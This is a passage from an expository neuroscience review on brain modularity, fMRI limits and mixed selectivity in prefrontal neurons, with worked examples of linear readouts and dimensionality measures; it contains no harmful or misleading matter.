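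Chater concludes that double dissociation fails as a general rule for discovering modules, but that evidence from patients can still rule out theories. A single patient such as WB is a challenge for any model of reading that can't lose the ability to read made-up words while still reading real ones. A double dissociation therefore shows that two abilities depend on the brain in different ways, but researchers need evidence about location to show that the abilities depend on separate parts.

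### The face area and the language network

Scans can provide some of that evidence. Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun located the fusiform face area in each person, then ran further tests that ruled out several simpler explanations of its preference for faces. The area responded more to intact faces than to scrambled ones, so it was not just reacting to patches of light and dark. It also responded more to faces than to houses or hands, which ruled out an equal response to any set of similar things or to any part of the body. Other researchers have used the same approach many times. *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex* (van Dyck, Hebart and Dobs, 2026) analysed face, body and scene areas in each of four people.

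A scan can show that a region is active when people look at faces, but not whether they need it to see faces. Electrical stimulation is a better test of this. Josef Parvizi and colleagues (2012) studied a patient who had electrodes on the surface of his brain for medical reasons. When they passed a current through electrodes over face-selective parts of the fusiform gyrus, faces looked distorted to him, while other objects changed much less. This is strong evidence that the region contributes to seeing faces in particular, though it comes from one patient.

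Noble, Curtiss and colleagues (2024), in *The tip of the iceberg*, point out that a current applied to one place can disturb the whole system, so the effects may not be due to that place alone. They argue that stimulation identifies a critical part of a network but may not reveal how far the network extends. This weakens the claim that the fusiform face area perceives faces by itself, but it does not explain why the patient's perception of faces suffered so much more than his perception of other things.

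The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and her group have made a similar case for language. In a 2011 study, Fedorenko, Michael Behr and Kanwisher had people read sentences and lists of made-up words, and looked for regions that responded more to the sentences. These regions were mostly in the frontal and temporal lobes of the left hemisphere. The researchers then measured the same regions while the same people did other things, including arithmetic, holding information in mind and listening to music. Most of the regions responded weakly or not at all to these activities.

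This result is surprising because language seems so closely tied to thinking. Evidence from brain damage is consistent with it, since some people who have lost most of their language can still do arithmetic and solve logical problems. The language network consists of several distant regions, so it is a module in the sense of a group of regions that work together. It also seems to be domain-specific. These scans do not show whether it is encapsulated.

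Fedorenko's group locates the language regions separately in each person, as Kanwisher's group did with the face area. Some language regions in the frontal lobe lie next to regions that respond to almost any difficult task, and their exact position varies from person to person. Averaging many brains together therefore mixes the two kinds of region and makes the language regions look less specialised than they are.

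### How a scan can make a region look too pure

Other steps in the analysis have the opposite effect, and make a region look more specialised than it is.

An fMRI scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and gives one value for each. In *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging*, Stelzer, Lohmann and colleagues (2014) estimate that 50 to 100 ordinary voxels reflect the activity of 50 to 100 million neurons, or about a million per voxel. Each voxel's value depends on the combined activity of all these neurons, so differences between them can cancel out.

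The imaginary neurons B and C, both with linear mixed selectivity, illustrate this. B fires more in the one-back task than in the oddball task, and C does the opposite. A voxel with equal numbers of neurons like B and like C would have these average rates.

| Neurons in the voxel | Cat, oddball | Car, oddball | Cat, one-back | Car, one-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 20 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
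| Average | 25 | 15 | 25 | 15 |

A voxel's selectivity is not a reliable guide to the selectivity of its neurons. When the average response depends on the picture and not on the task, the voxel seems to have pure selectivity, even if none of its neurons do. Averaging can also make a voxel seem mixed when its neurons are not. If half of them respond only to faces and half only to bodies, the voxel responds to both.

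Many researchers then blur the data, replacing the value of each voxel with a weighted average of its own value and those of its neighbours. Blurring reduces noise and makes it easier to compare people whose brains differ in shape. Stelzer and colleagues calculate that, with voxels 3 millimetres wide and a typical blur of 6 millimetres, more than 90% of the signal at any point comes from neighbouring voxels. If most of the cortex in an area responds most strongly to faces, a small patch within it that responds most strongly to something else could easily disappear from the blurred data.

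Researchers then subtract the response to one category from the response to another. Suppose a region's signal rises by 2% when people look at faces and by 1.2% when they look at objects. The difference is 0.8%, so a map of "faces minus objects" will show a face region, but it will not show that the region responded to objects more than half as strongly as to faces. The result also depends on which categories the researchers included. The scans that van Dyck and colleagues used to locate their regions compared faces, bodies, places, written characters and objects, so a strong response to food would not have appeared as a separate preference.

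Researchers have to decide which differences in brain activity are large enough to count. A scan of the whole brain involves about 50,000 voxels. If researchers tested each one at the usual 5% level, about 2,500 would pass by chance even if none had responded. They therefore set a stricter threshold and colour in only the voxels that pass it. A voxel that narrowly fails looks the same on the map as one that did not respond, so a gradual change across the cortex can look like a region with a sharp edge.

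Many studies also require a minimum number of neighbouring voxels to pass the statistical threshold together. In simulations with heavily blurred data, Stelzer and colleagues found that only groups of more than about 80 voxels counted as significant, so smaller patches could not appear on the map even if they were real.

Averaging across people can also mislead. Stelzer and colleagues simulated groups of 20 people and found that a strong enough effect at one place in the brain could make the group result highly significant even when half the people had no effect there. A region that matters to everyone can also disappear from the average if its location differs from person to person. Locating regions in each person separately avoids this problem, but it still relies on subtraction and a threshold.

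### Information outside the preferred region

James Haxby and colleagues avoided part of the problem in a 2001 study by comparing whole patterns of activity. They showed people pictures of faces, houses, cats, chairs and other things, recorded the activity of many voxels on the underside of the brain, and split each person's data into two halves. If the pattern for chairs in one half was more like the pattern for chairs in the other half than like the pattern for shoes, the voxels carried information that distinguished chairs from shoes.

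The patterns distinguished the categories well, even when Haxby and colleagues left out the voxels that responded most strongly to the category in question. Information about faces was therefore present outside the face area. The voxels that responded most strongly to faces also carried information about other things. Haxby and colleagues concluded that the brain represents faces and objects in a distributed and overlapping way.

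Defenders of specialised regions can reply that the brain may not use all of this information, so only a few regions may be critical for perceiving a category even if information about it is widespread. For example, voxels outside the face area might respond slightly differently to faces because faces are round, without contributing to face recognition. Parvizi's patient supports this reply, because stimulating his face-selective cortex changed how he saw faces much more than how he saw other objects.

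Recordings from monkeys suggest that the answer also depends on how narrow the category is. Miyakawa, Majima and colleagues (2018), in *Heterogeneous Redistribution of Facial Subcategory Information Within and Outside the Face-Selective Domain*, placed 60 fine electrodes, 1.2 millimetres apart, in the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques. This area, on the side and underside of the brain, helps monkeys recognise objects. The researchers also placed 60 electrodes on its surface, where each picks up the combined activity of more cells.

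The sites that distinguished faces from other things formed a cluster that stayed in much the same place throughout the response. But the sites that carried information about whose face it was, which way it was turned, or whether it was human or monkey were spread beyond the cluster. Combining signals over several millimetres made the difference between faces and other things clearer but blurred the finer distinctions. If the same is true of people, an fMRI voxel will tend to pick up the broad category and miss the detail.

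Van Dyck and colleagues looked for finer structure in human face, body and scene areas with an unusually large set of scans. Each of the four people saw 10,000 photographs of everyday scenes, three times each, in a powerful scanner with voxels 1.8 millimetres wide. Instead of comparing categories chosen in advance, the researchers used a method that explains the response of every voxel as a sum of a few underlying patterns, which they call dimensions:

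response of voxel v to image i ≈ Σ_d W_id H_dv

W_id is the strength of dimension d in the response to image i, and H_dv is the contribution of that dimension to voxel v. Neither can be negative, so the dimensions cannot cancel each other out. The researchers kept the dimensions that appeared in all four people. To interpret each one, they asked 38 other people to describe the pictures that scored highest on it, and used an AI model trained on images and captions to choose the best descriptions.

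One study found eight dimensions shared across people in the fusiform face area, 20 in the body area and 10 in the scene area. The most consistent dimension in each area matched its preferred category, but the face area also had dimensions for animals, food and text, among others. The shared dimensions accounted for 29% to 39% of the variation in the voxels' responses, so much of the activity was either noise or particular to each person.

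One explanation is that the researchers drew the face area too broadly and included voxels with only a weak preference for faces. They tested this by checking whether the most selective voxels responded to fewer dimensions. They found no sign of this in the body and scene areas, where the correlations were −0.03 and −0.01. In the face area the correlation was 0.23, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). The study had only four participants, so a modest relationship there remains possible.

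The dimensions formed separate clusters within each area, and many also appeared in other areas. For example, a face dimension that the researchers derived from the body area also appeared in several face areas. They conclude that specialised areas and gradual maps of features are two views of the same organisation.

Some of the overlap may come from the photographs, since faces in everyday pictures usually appear with bodies. Van Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of images affects which dimensions they find. They also say that the cells within a voxel could be more narrowly selective than the voxel. Their results are strong evidence that a face area is not uniform, but don't show whether its individual neurons mix faces with other things.

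### The call to stop assuming localisation

Noble and colleagues go further and argue that human neuroscience relies too much on localisation, the practice of matching mental functions to particular areas. They give three reasons, taken from the philosopher Joseph McCaffrey. Most areas seem to take part in several mental abilities. Different systems can support the same ability, which helps explain why some people recover language or vision after brain damage. What an area does also depends on the situation and on activity in the rest of the brain.

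Noble and colleagues also describe a vicious circle in which researchers use methods that isolate regions, then choose those regions for their next studies and analyse them with the same methods. These methods detect only the strongest part of a signal that may extend over most of the brain, so each round of studies seems to confirm that the function is local. Noble and colleagues recommend methods that model many areas at once, and cite evidence that these have more statistical power and give more reproducible results.

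Their position is less extreme than the title suggests. They reject the idea that all parts of the brain are interchangeable, count language among the successes of localisation, and expect more specialised circuits for the senses and for fast, automatic reactions. Fodor made a similar division between perception and thought, though he based it on how information flows.

Their argument is strongest for complex traits and mental illnesses, where searches for a responsible region have often produced weak or unreliable results. It is weaker for the face area and the language network, which researchers have found in one person after another. Even there, it gives good reason to doubt that the mapped region is the whole system.

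### Modules in maps of connections

Noble and colleagues recommend network science as one alternative. Its modules are groups of closely linked regions, which researchers find by searching for the grouping with the highest modularity score, Q.

For example, suppose there are six regions. Regions 1, 2 and 3 are all linked to one another, and so are regions 4, 5 and 6. One more link joins region 3 to region 4, making seven in total. In the usual chance model, the expected number of links between two regions is the product of their link counts divided by twice the total number of links in the network. This table gives Q for three possible groupings and two values of γ, the setting that controls the size of the groups.

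| Grouping | Q when γ = 1 | Q when γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| All six regions together | 0 | 0.80 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| 1, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, 6 | 0.08 | 0.36 |

With γ at its usual setting of 1, the best grouping is the obvious one, with two modules. With the same links and γ at 0.2, the best grouping is a single module containing everything. A real brain map has too many possible groupings to check, so computers start with each region on its own and keep merging groups as long as Q rises. Researchers often repeat the search because different runs can give different answers.

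Q depends only on the connections between regions, so a high value does not show that a group of regions has a particular function. Researchers have to establish that separately, for instance by checking which tasks activate the regions. There is some evidence that connections and function are related. Van Dyck and colleagues cite work by David Osher and colleagues (2016), who found that the connections of a piece of cortex predict which visual categories it responds to most strongly. That would help to explain why the face area is in much the same place in most people. But a region's connections to other regions don't determine how many variables each of its neurons responds to.

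## What do single neurons in prefrontal and parietal cortex respond to?

To find out how many variables a neuron responds to, researchers have to record from it directly, usually in a macaque monkey trained on a task. They often looked for, and often found, neurons with one clear preference. The same recordings contained many neurons with no clear preference, which researchers began to study more closely in the 2010s.

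### The search for clear preferences

Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, describe much research on behaving animals as reverse engineering, in which researchers try to identify specialised components and work out what each one does. They write that researchers "often find the components they are looking for", but also find many cells that are hard to interpret.

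Such cells are easy to miss. An experimenter who moves an electrode until a cell responds to the expected stimulus, and records only there, will mostly collect cells of the expected kind. Averaging can hide others. The imaginary neuron D fires more for cats in one task and more for cars in the other, so its average rate is 15 spikes per second for cats, for cars and in each task. A researcher who compares only these averages will conclude that neuron D ignores both the picture and the task, although its rate doubles or halves whenever just one of them changes.

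A rough calculation in Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) suggests that many neurons are used in more than one task. Training a monkey on a demanding task engages about 40% of the cells that researchers sample at random from prefrontal cortex. If each cell served only one task, the monkey would run out of cells after two or three tasks. But this doesn't show what kind of mixed selectivity the cells have. A cell could respond only to colour in one task and only to shape in another, so it would seem purely selective in recordings from either task alone.

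### A memory task with 24 conditions

Rigotti and colleagues analysed recordings that Melissa Warden and Earl Miller had made from 237 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys saw two objects, one after the other, and had to remember them and their order. The first object came from a set of four, and the second was one of the remaining three. After a delay, the monkeys did one of two tasks. In the recognition task, they saw another sequence and released a bar if it matched the first. In the recall task, they saw three objects at once and had to look at the two they remembered, in the right order. The tasks alternated in blocks of 100 to 150 trials. The four first objects, three second objects and two tasks made 24 conditions.

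Most of the neurons responded to at least one of the three variables at some point in the trial. In their main text, Rigotti and colleagues say only that "a large proportion" had nonlinear mixed selectivity. One such cell responded to a particular object when it came first, and more strongly in the recognition task. Another responded to two of the objects when they came second, but only in the recall task and only after one particular first object.

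Rigotti and colleagues then tested whether the population carried information that single cells did not seem to have. They trained a computer program to identify the task and the two objects from the firing rates, and at its best it was nearly always right. They then removed each neuron's simple preference for one variable, such as the task, by adding noise until the neuron's average rate was the same in both tasks, while preserving the differences between individual conditions. The program could still identify the task well above chance, and it could also identify the objects after the same treatment.

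A made-up example shows how this is possible. In the recognition task, a neuron might fire at 12 spikes per second for three of the objects and at 4 for the fourth. In the recall task, it might fire at 8 for the same three and at 16 for the fourth. The average is 10 in both tasks, but someone who guesses "recognition" whenever the rate is above 10 will be right for six of the eight combinations, and can do better by using several neurons whose exceptions are different objects. This also explains why the program was at chance level early in the trial, when the monkey had not yet seen any objects to which the neurons could respond differently in the two tasks. Its accuracy rose as the monkey had more to remember.

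Warden and Miller had not recorded all 237 neurons at once, so Rigotti and colleagues combined cells from different sessions into artificial populations. These populations don't preserve any tendency of cells to vary together from trial to trial, but the team found that this made little difference to decoding accuracy.

### What changed when the monkeys made mistakes

Rigotti and colleagues also measured the population's dimensionality, which they defined as the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways a linear readout can divide the conditions into two groups. There are about 17 million ways to divide 24 conditions. When they enlarged the population with artificial neurons, made by relabelling the objects in the real recordings, a linear readout could make essentially all of these divisions, so the dimensionality reached its maximum of 24. Simulated neurons with pure selectivity reached less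 than 8, which corresponds to fewer than 256 divisions.

Rigotti and colleagues had enough error trials to compare with correct ones only in the recall task, which has 12 conditions, and only for 121 neurons. The dimensionality was close to its maximum of 12 on correct trials and much lower on error trials. But the program could identify both objects equally accurately on correct and error trials, so forgetting the objects apparently did not cause the monkeys' mistakes.

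Rigotti and colleagues split each neuron's response into a linear and a nonlinear part to find out what had changed. Dimensionality was still lower on error trials than on correct trials after they removed the linear part, but the difference was no longer significant after they removed the nonlinear part. The drop therefore came from the nonlinear mixing. Differences in the number of trials, the average firing rate or the variability of single neurons did not explain it.

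This is the best evidence that nonlinear mixing matters for behaviour, but it is a correlation. Rigotti and colleagues argue that neurons with strong nonlinear mixing are also more sensitive to influences the experimenter can't control. If a monkey's attention wandered, that could have separately disrupted the nonlinear responses and caused the mistake.

### Motion, colour and context

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, studied how a monkey uses one part of what it sees and ignores another. They showed two macaques a patch of moving red and green dots. A cue told the monkeys to judge either the main direction of motion or the main colour. The monkeys answered by looking at one of two targets. The researchers recorded in and around the frontal eye field, a part of prefrontal cortex that helps control eye movements.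 They analysed 388 single units, each probably one neuron, and 1,014 multi-units, which mix the spikes of several nearby cells.

Single neurons seemed to respond to a mixture of the coming choice, the cue, the motion and the colour. Mante and colleagues therefore looked at the whole population. They treated its activity at each moment as a point in a space, and looked for the direction in which the point moved as each variable changed. The idea is the same as adding the rates of the imaginary neurons B and C to find the picture and subtracting them to find the task. The four variables had separate directions, even though single neurons mixed them.

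Irrelevant information had a substantial effect on prefrontal activity. This was surprising because neuroscientists widely assumed that the brain filters out such information, like the colour of the dots when the monkey is judging motion, before it reaches the cells that make the decision. In one monkey, strong motion moved the population activity further along the motion direction when it was irrelevant than moderate motion did when it was relevant, yet the irrelevant motion hardly affected the monkey's choice. Mante and colleagues concluded that the selection happens in the prefrontal circuit that also makes the decision. The colour results from the other monkey were ambiguous and could have fitted early filtering.

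Later modelling makes this conclusion less certain. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, modelled prefrontal responses and found two mechanisms that fitted them equally well. In one, the cue changed how prefrontal cells influence one another. In the other, it slightly changed the signals that prefrontal cortex receives. The recordings therefore don't settle where the selection happens.

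The mixing that Mante and colleagues found also seems to differ from the mixing in the memory task. The cue hardly changed the directions for motion and choice. It mostly shifted the whole population's activity, which is what linear mixed selectivity would produce. If the cue had changed those directions, single neurons would have shown complex nonlinear interactions between the cue and the other variables.

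### Prefrontal against parietal cortex

Unlike these two studies, *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple percentage of neurons with nonlinear mixed selectivity, and it is small. The researchers recorded from two macaques that had to remember the position of a white square. Three seconds after the square vanished, a second one appeared. If it was in the same place, the monkey had to keep looking at the centre of the screen, and if not, it had to look at the second square.

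The researchers counted a neuron as nonlinear if its preference for certain positions depended on whether the square came first or second. They then repeated the analysis with other variables.

| Position combined with | Prefrontal neurons | Parietal neurons |
|---|---|---|
| First or second square | 8.7% of 404 | 4.4% of 654 |
| First square or the delay after it | 11.5% of 362 | 5.7% of 624 |
| Reward or no reward | near chance, of 314 | near chance, of 500 |

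Prefrontal neurons were also more likely to respond to position at all, which alone could have produced more nonlinear cells. When Dang and colleagues resampled the neurons so that both areas were equally likely to respond to position, the gap in the first row narrowed but remained statistically significant (8.6% against 6.6%).

The test behind these percentages would label about 5% of neurons as nonlinear by chance even if none were. That would be about 20 prefrontal and 33 parietal neurons in the first row, but Dang and colleagues found 35 and 29. So the parietal figure is no higher than chance, and the prefrontal figure is only modestly higher. Parietal neurons may still mix other variables, but the evidence that they did so in this task is weak.

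Dang and colleagues also looked for the drop on error trials that Rigotti and colleagues had found. They measured how strongly the two variables interact as a ratio to the noise, which is about 1 when there is only noise. In prefrontal neurons the ratio averaged 0.95 on correct trials and 0.96 on error trials. This doesn't confirm the earlier result, but it is only weak evidence against it, because there was so little nonlinear mixing on correct trials that a drop would be hard to detect. Dang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that they had fewer error trials than correct ones.

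The two groups may disagree partly because they measured different things. Dang and colleagues tested each neuron for one particular interaction, while Rigotti and colleagues measured what a readout could do with the whole population. Many weak interactions could be useful together even if few were significant alone. The memory task also gave the neurons more to combine, with two objects, their order and two kinds of test.

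Recordings from human parietal cortex are rare. *Partially Mixed Selectivity in Human Posterior Parietal Association Cortex* (Zhang, Aflalo and colleagues, 2017) reports recordings from electrodes implanted there in a paralysed person, who attempted or imagined moving the hand or shoulder on the left or right side of the body. Single neurons responded to various combinations of these variables. The hand and the shoulder were mixed, so the same patch of cortex served both. The side of the body and whether the movement was attempted or imagined were not freely mixed, because the body part determined how the neurons represented them. Zhang and colleagues called this "partially mixed" selectivity. The finding comes from one person, but it shows that the same neurons can mix some variables and represent others in a more structured way.

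### A choice and then an eye movement

A monkey that answers by moving its eyes may be deciding what it sees or only where to look. Charlton and Goris (2024), in *Abstract deliberation by visuomotor neurons in prefrontal cortex*, separated these two decisions. Two macaques judged whether a pattern was tilted clockwise or counterclockwise, and answered by looking at a target with the matching tilt. The targets swapped places at random, so "clockwise" sometimes meant looking left and sometimes right. The researchers recorded 126 units in one monkey and 363 in the other, from a prefrontal area that helps select eye movements.

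Many of the units carried information about both the tilt and the direction of the eye movement, at different times. In about two-thirds of the units in each monkey, the tilt signal was strongest before the cue to respond, and in a similar share, the direction signal was strongest after it. Units with a strong signal for one tended to have a strong signal for the other, but a unit's preferred tilt had no obvious relation to its preferred direction.

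The population as a whole first represented the choice and then the movement. Stronger tilts produced a stronger choice signal, as expected if the cells were weighing evidence, but had much less effect on the movement signal. Charlton and Goris concluded that cells involved in choosing actions also take part in more abstract decisions. The other explanation they considered, that the monkeys worked out the tilt and the movement together, fitted much worse in one monkey but better in 8 of 13 sessions in the other.

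This recording complicates the idea that a neuron has a fixed kind of selectivity. A researcher could easily classify this neuron as responding to the tilt by looking only at the period before the cue, or to the movement by looking only at the period after it.

### Neurons that respond to one variable

Some neurons seem to respond to only one variable. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, Viswanathan, Stein and Nieder (2024) trained two monkeys to decide whether two displays of one, three or nine dots had the same number. A red or blue cue later showed the monkeys whether to hold or release a bar, so they could not plan the movement while deciding.

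Of 691 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex, 117 were selective for the decision, and 68 of those (58%) were selective for nothing else the researchers tested. Neurons that responded to the numbers were more often mixed. Of the 115 that were selective for the first number, only 39 (34%) responded to that alone, and the share was the same for the second number. Viswanathan and colleagues also trained a program to read the decision from the population. Late in the second display, the program could read the decision with almost 100% accuracy, but it could not predict which movement the monkey would make.

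This part of prefrontal cortex had a large group of neurons with apparently pure selectivity for an abstract decision, alongside neurons that mixed numbers and decisions. But the 58% may be too high. A neuron counts as pure if the tests detect an effect of one variable but not the others, and they can miss an effect that is weak or measured in too few trials. The neuron might also respond to something the researchers did not vary.

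### Three tasks in one session

Most experiments use one or two tasks, so they can't show whether the same cells also represent which task the animal is doing. Mouille, Gaillard and colleagues (2025), in *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes*, had two macaques do three tasks in each session. In two tasks, the monkeys watched a spot on the screen for a change in brightness. The cue appeared at that spot in one task and near the centre of the screen in the other. In the third task, they remembered a position and later looked at it.

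The researchers recorded from the frontal eye fields on both sides of the brain. The population's activity differed among the three tasks, and the patterns for the two attention tasks were more like each other than like the pattern for the memory task. Some of the information about the task was independent of information about position, but the rest was not, so the way the population represented a position depended on the task. This is nonlinear mixing.

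Mouille and colleagues mostly used multi-unit activity, which, like an fMRI voxel, can seem to show mixed selectivity even when the individual cells do not. The memory task always came last, because the monkeys preferred it and refused to go back to the others afterwards. Tiredness or thirst could therefore explain some of the difference between the memory task and the attention tasks, but not the difference between the two attention tasks, whose order varied.

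### Training and the choice of variables

Nearly all of these animals had learned their tasks before the recordings began, so some of the mixing could be a product of training. *Emergence of Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in Prefrontal Cortex after Training* (Dang, Jaffe and colleagues, 2021) compared prefrontal neurons before and after training, using data from six macaques. Before training, the monkeys only had to look at the centre of the screen while squares or other shapes appeared. Four of them then learned to remember a stimulus's position, its shape, or both. The researchers recorded every neuron their electrodes picked up, whatever it responded to.

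Training modestly increased the share of neurons with nonlinear mixed selectivity in the position task, but not in the shape task. The increase was largest in area 9/46, in the upper middle part of lateral prefrontal cortex. Having to remember position and shape together did not increase the mixing of shape with other variables, although combining them would seem most useful in that task. Dang and colleagues found no evidence, here or in their later study, that nonlinear mixing predicted whether a monkey would answer correctly.

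The evidence that learning matters is clearer in mice. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* describes mice that learned to run through a virtual or physical maze, remember a visual cue and compare it with a second one to decide which way to turn.

In a control experiment in that mouse study, other mice ran through the same maze and saw the same cues, but got a reward without making a choice. These mice had fewer mixed cells, which suggests that the mixing did not come only from vision, for example from one cue dulling the response to the next. In posterior cortex, the mixed cells emerged as mice learned the task.

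Learning can also make a population's activity simpler. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* describes recordings from 376 neurons in two macaques, starting on the first day they saw the task. The monkeys saw a colour (blue or green) and then a shape (square or diamond). Only the combination predicted whether they would get a reward, so they had to combine the two nonlinearly to anticipate it. Even so, the dimensionality of the prefrontal activity fell as they learned, possibly because they needed only this one combination and could lose others. Recordings from a fully trained animal would not have shown this change.

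*Local organization of spatial and shape information in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports that neighbouring neurons had similar selectivity even in untrained monkeys, so some of the local order in prefrontal cortex exists before any laboratory training.

Whether a neuron looks mixed also depends on which variables researchers test. *Persistent Activity During Working Memory From Front to Back* raises the possibility that apparently mixed neurons represent some variable that nobody has discovered yet. For example, in the 2022 study of remembered positions, one position on the screen was special in each session, and the monkeys gradually learned which one it was. A cell that responded to how expected a position was would seem to mix position with time, because the monkeys' expectations changed during the session.

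The number of conditions also limits the dimensionality an experiment can measure. The task Rigotti and colleagues used had 24 conditions, so the dimensionality they measured could not exceed 24. A monkey outside the laboratory meets far more situations, and maximal dimensionality in the memory task doesn't show how many of them its prefrontal neurons could tell apart.

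## What does a group of neurons gain when its members mix variables?

When some neurons in a group mix variables nonlinearly, a linear readout of the group's activity can support more kinds of decisions. Mixing can also make the group's activity patterns easier to tell apart when the neurons are noisy. The main drawback is that a code suited to every possible decision can make it hard for an animal to apply what it has learned in one situation to another.

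### Four conditions and sixteen rules

Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed selectivity*, give the example of a mouse that finds an unfamiliar fruit. Mice treat a food as safer if they have smelled it on another mouse's breath. Suppose the mouse smells banana or strawberry on a companion's breath and then finds one of the two fruits. It should eat the fruit only if it matches the smell.

Let C be 1 if the companion smelled of strawberry and 0 if it smelled of banana, and let S be 1 if the fruit is a strawberry and 0 if it is a banana. These two variables give four conditions. A rule for eating assigns "eat" or "leave" to each condition, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible rules, including "always eat" and "never eat".

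Suppose the mouse has two neurons with pure selectivity. Neuron 1 fires at rate C and neuron 2 at rate S, where 1 is a high rate and 0 is silence. On a graph with one neuron's rate on each axis, the four conditions are the corners of a square: (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A linear readout divides this graph with a straight line, and the mouse eats in the conditions on one side of it.

A straight line can implement fourteen of the rules. For "eat strawberries", the readout gives neuron 1 a weight of 0 and neuron 2 a weight of 1, with a threshold of 0.5. For "eat only if both are strawberry", both weights are 1 and the threshold is 1.5. The two rules it can't implement are "eat if exactly one of them is strawberry" and its opposite, "eat if both are or neither is". The second is the matching rule, which the mouse needs.

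No choice of weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ will work for the matching rule. The mouse must eat when both are banana, so 0 > θ, and when both are strawberry, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. But the mouse must not eat in the other two conditions, so w₁ and w₂ can each be no more than θ, and their sum can be no more than 2θ, which contradicts the previous inequality.

We can now add neuron 3, which fires only when both the breath and the fruit are strawberry. Its rate is S × C, so it has nonlinear mixed selectivity. The readout can then use weights of −1 for neuron 1, −1 for neuron 2 and 2 for neuron 3, with a threshold of −0.5.

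| Breath | Fruit | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Weighted total | Above −0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | Banana | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes, eat |
| Strawberry | Banana | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | no, leave |
| Banana | Strawberry | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | no, leave |
| Strawberry | Strawberry | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes, eat |

Reversing the signs of the weights and the threshold gives weights of 1, 1 and −2 and a threshold of 0.5, which produce the "exactly one" rule. The readout can still compute the other fourteen rules by giving neuron 3 a weight of 0, so it can now compute all sixteen.

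Adding a neuron with linear mixed selectivity would not have helped, because its rate would be a weighted sum of the rates of neurons 1 and 2, which the readout can already compute. Tye and colleagues show that, in a three-dimensional graph, such a neuron only tilts the flat shape that the four points make, whereas a neuron with nonlinear mixed selectivity lifts one point off the plane and turns the shape into a tetrahedron.

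*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* describes real neurons that resemble neuron 3. Mice faced a matching problem of the same form in a maze, and some cells in their posterior cortex responded to just one of the trial types. A fairly small number of these cells were enough to represent the direction of the reward accurately.

The share of rules that a linear readout cannot make grows quickly with the number of variables. With two yes/no variables and one pure neuron for each, the readout can make 14 of the 16 possible rules. With three variables it can make 104 of 256, and with four it can make 1,882 of 65,536, or less than 3%.

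The number of conditions grows too quickly for any brain to mix every variable. Ten yes/no variables have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have more than a million. Tye and colleagues suggest that the brain mixes only the variables that matter for the current task. If twenty variables were split evenly between two tasks, about 2,000 neurons could cover both, instead of a million. Tye and colleagues also propose that brain rhythms and chemical signals help select which variables to mix, but this is more speculative than the geometric argument for mixing.

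### Measuring dimensionality and separability

One measure of what a readout can get from a population is separability, the share of the possible two-way divisions that a linear readout can make. In the worked example, separability is 14 out of 16, or 87.5%, for the two pure neurons, and 100% with neuron 3 added.

Another common measure is the participation ratio, which describes how evenly the activity is spread over different directions. A researcher first finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. The variance along each direction is an eigenvalue, written λ. The participation ratio is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues, divided by the sum of their squares:

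participation ratio = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

If the variance is the same in three directions and zero in all others, the ratio is 3. If nearly all of it lies in one direction, the ratio is close to 1.

For the square, both eigenvalues are 0.25, so the participation ratio is 0.5² / 0.125 = 2. Adding neuron 3 makes the eigenvalues about 0.40, 0.25 and 0.04. The ratio rises only to 2.12 because the new direction contains about 6% of the variance, even though the readout can now make every division.

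If the third neuron instead fires when exactly one of the two is strawberry, the three eigenvalues are all 0.25 and the participation ratio is 3, but the separability is still 100%. So a population's separability can't be worked out from its participation ratio.

The logarithmic measure that Rigotti and colleagues used gives a dimensionality of 4 for sixteen divisions, although four points can span only three directions. Fusi and colleagues explain that the extra dimension comes from the readout's adjustable threshold.

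Noise complicates all these measures. If a researcher estimates the four points from a few trials each, random errors will push them off a plane even when the true points lie on it. A readout might then seem able to follow the matching rule but fail on new trials. Fusi and colleagues therefore recommend counting only divisions that still work on trials the readout was not trained on.

### The cost of mixing

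A code can work well for arbitrary divisions of conditions because it treats each condition as a separate case. But an animal often needs to treat a new case like an old one. For example, a mouse that has learned to recognise strawberries after meeting banana-scented companions should also recognise them after meeting strawberry-scented companions.

Suppose a readout learns to identify the fruit only from occasions when the companion smelled of banana. With the two pure neurons, the points for those occasions are (0, 0) and (0, 1), so the readout learns to rely on neuron 2 and ignore neuron 1. This rule still works when the companion smells of strawberry.

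Now the group gains neuron 3, the "exactly one" neuron, at full strength. In training, neurons 2 and 3 are both silent for the banana and both active for the strawberry, so the readout that separates the two fruits most widely gives the two neurons equal weight and sets its threshold at 1. When the companion smells of strawberry, neuron 3 instead fires for the banana and is silent for the strawberry. The total is then 0 + 1 = 1 for the banana and 1 + 0 = 1 for the strawberry. Both totals are exactly at the threshold, so the readout does no better than chance.

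The problem disappears if neuron 3 fires at half that rate. The readout then learns weights of 1 for neuron 2 and 0.5 for neuron 3, with a threshold of 0.625. With the strawberry-scented companion, the banana gives a total of 0.25 and the strawberry gives 1, so the readout identifies both correctly.

| Third neuron | Participation ratio | Possible rules | Does the fruit readout work with a new companion? |
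|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 14 of 16 | Yes |
| Fires for strawberry and strawberry | 2.12 | 16 of 16 | Partly |
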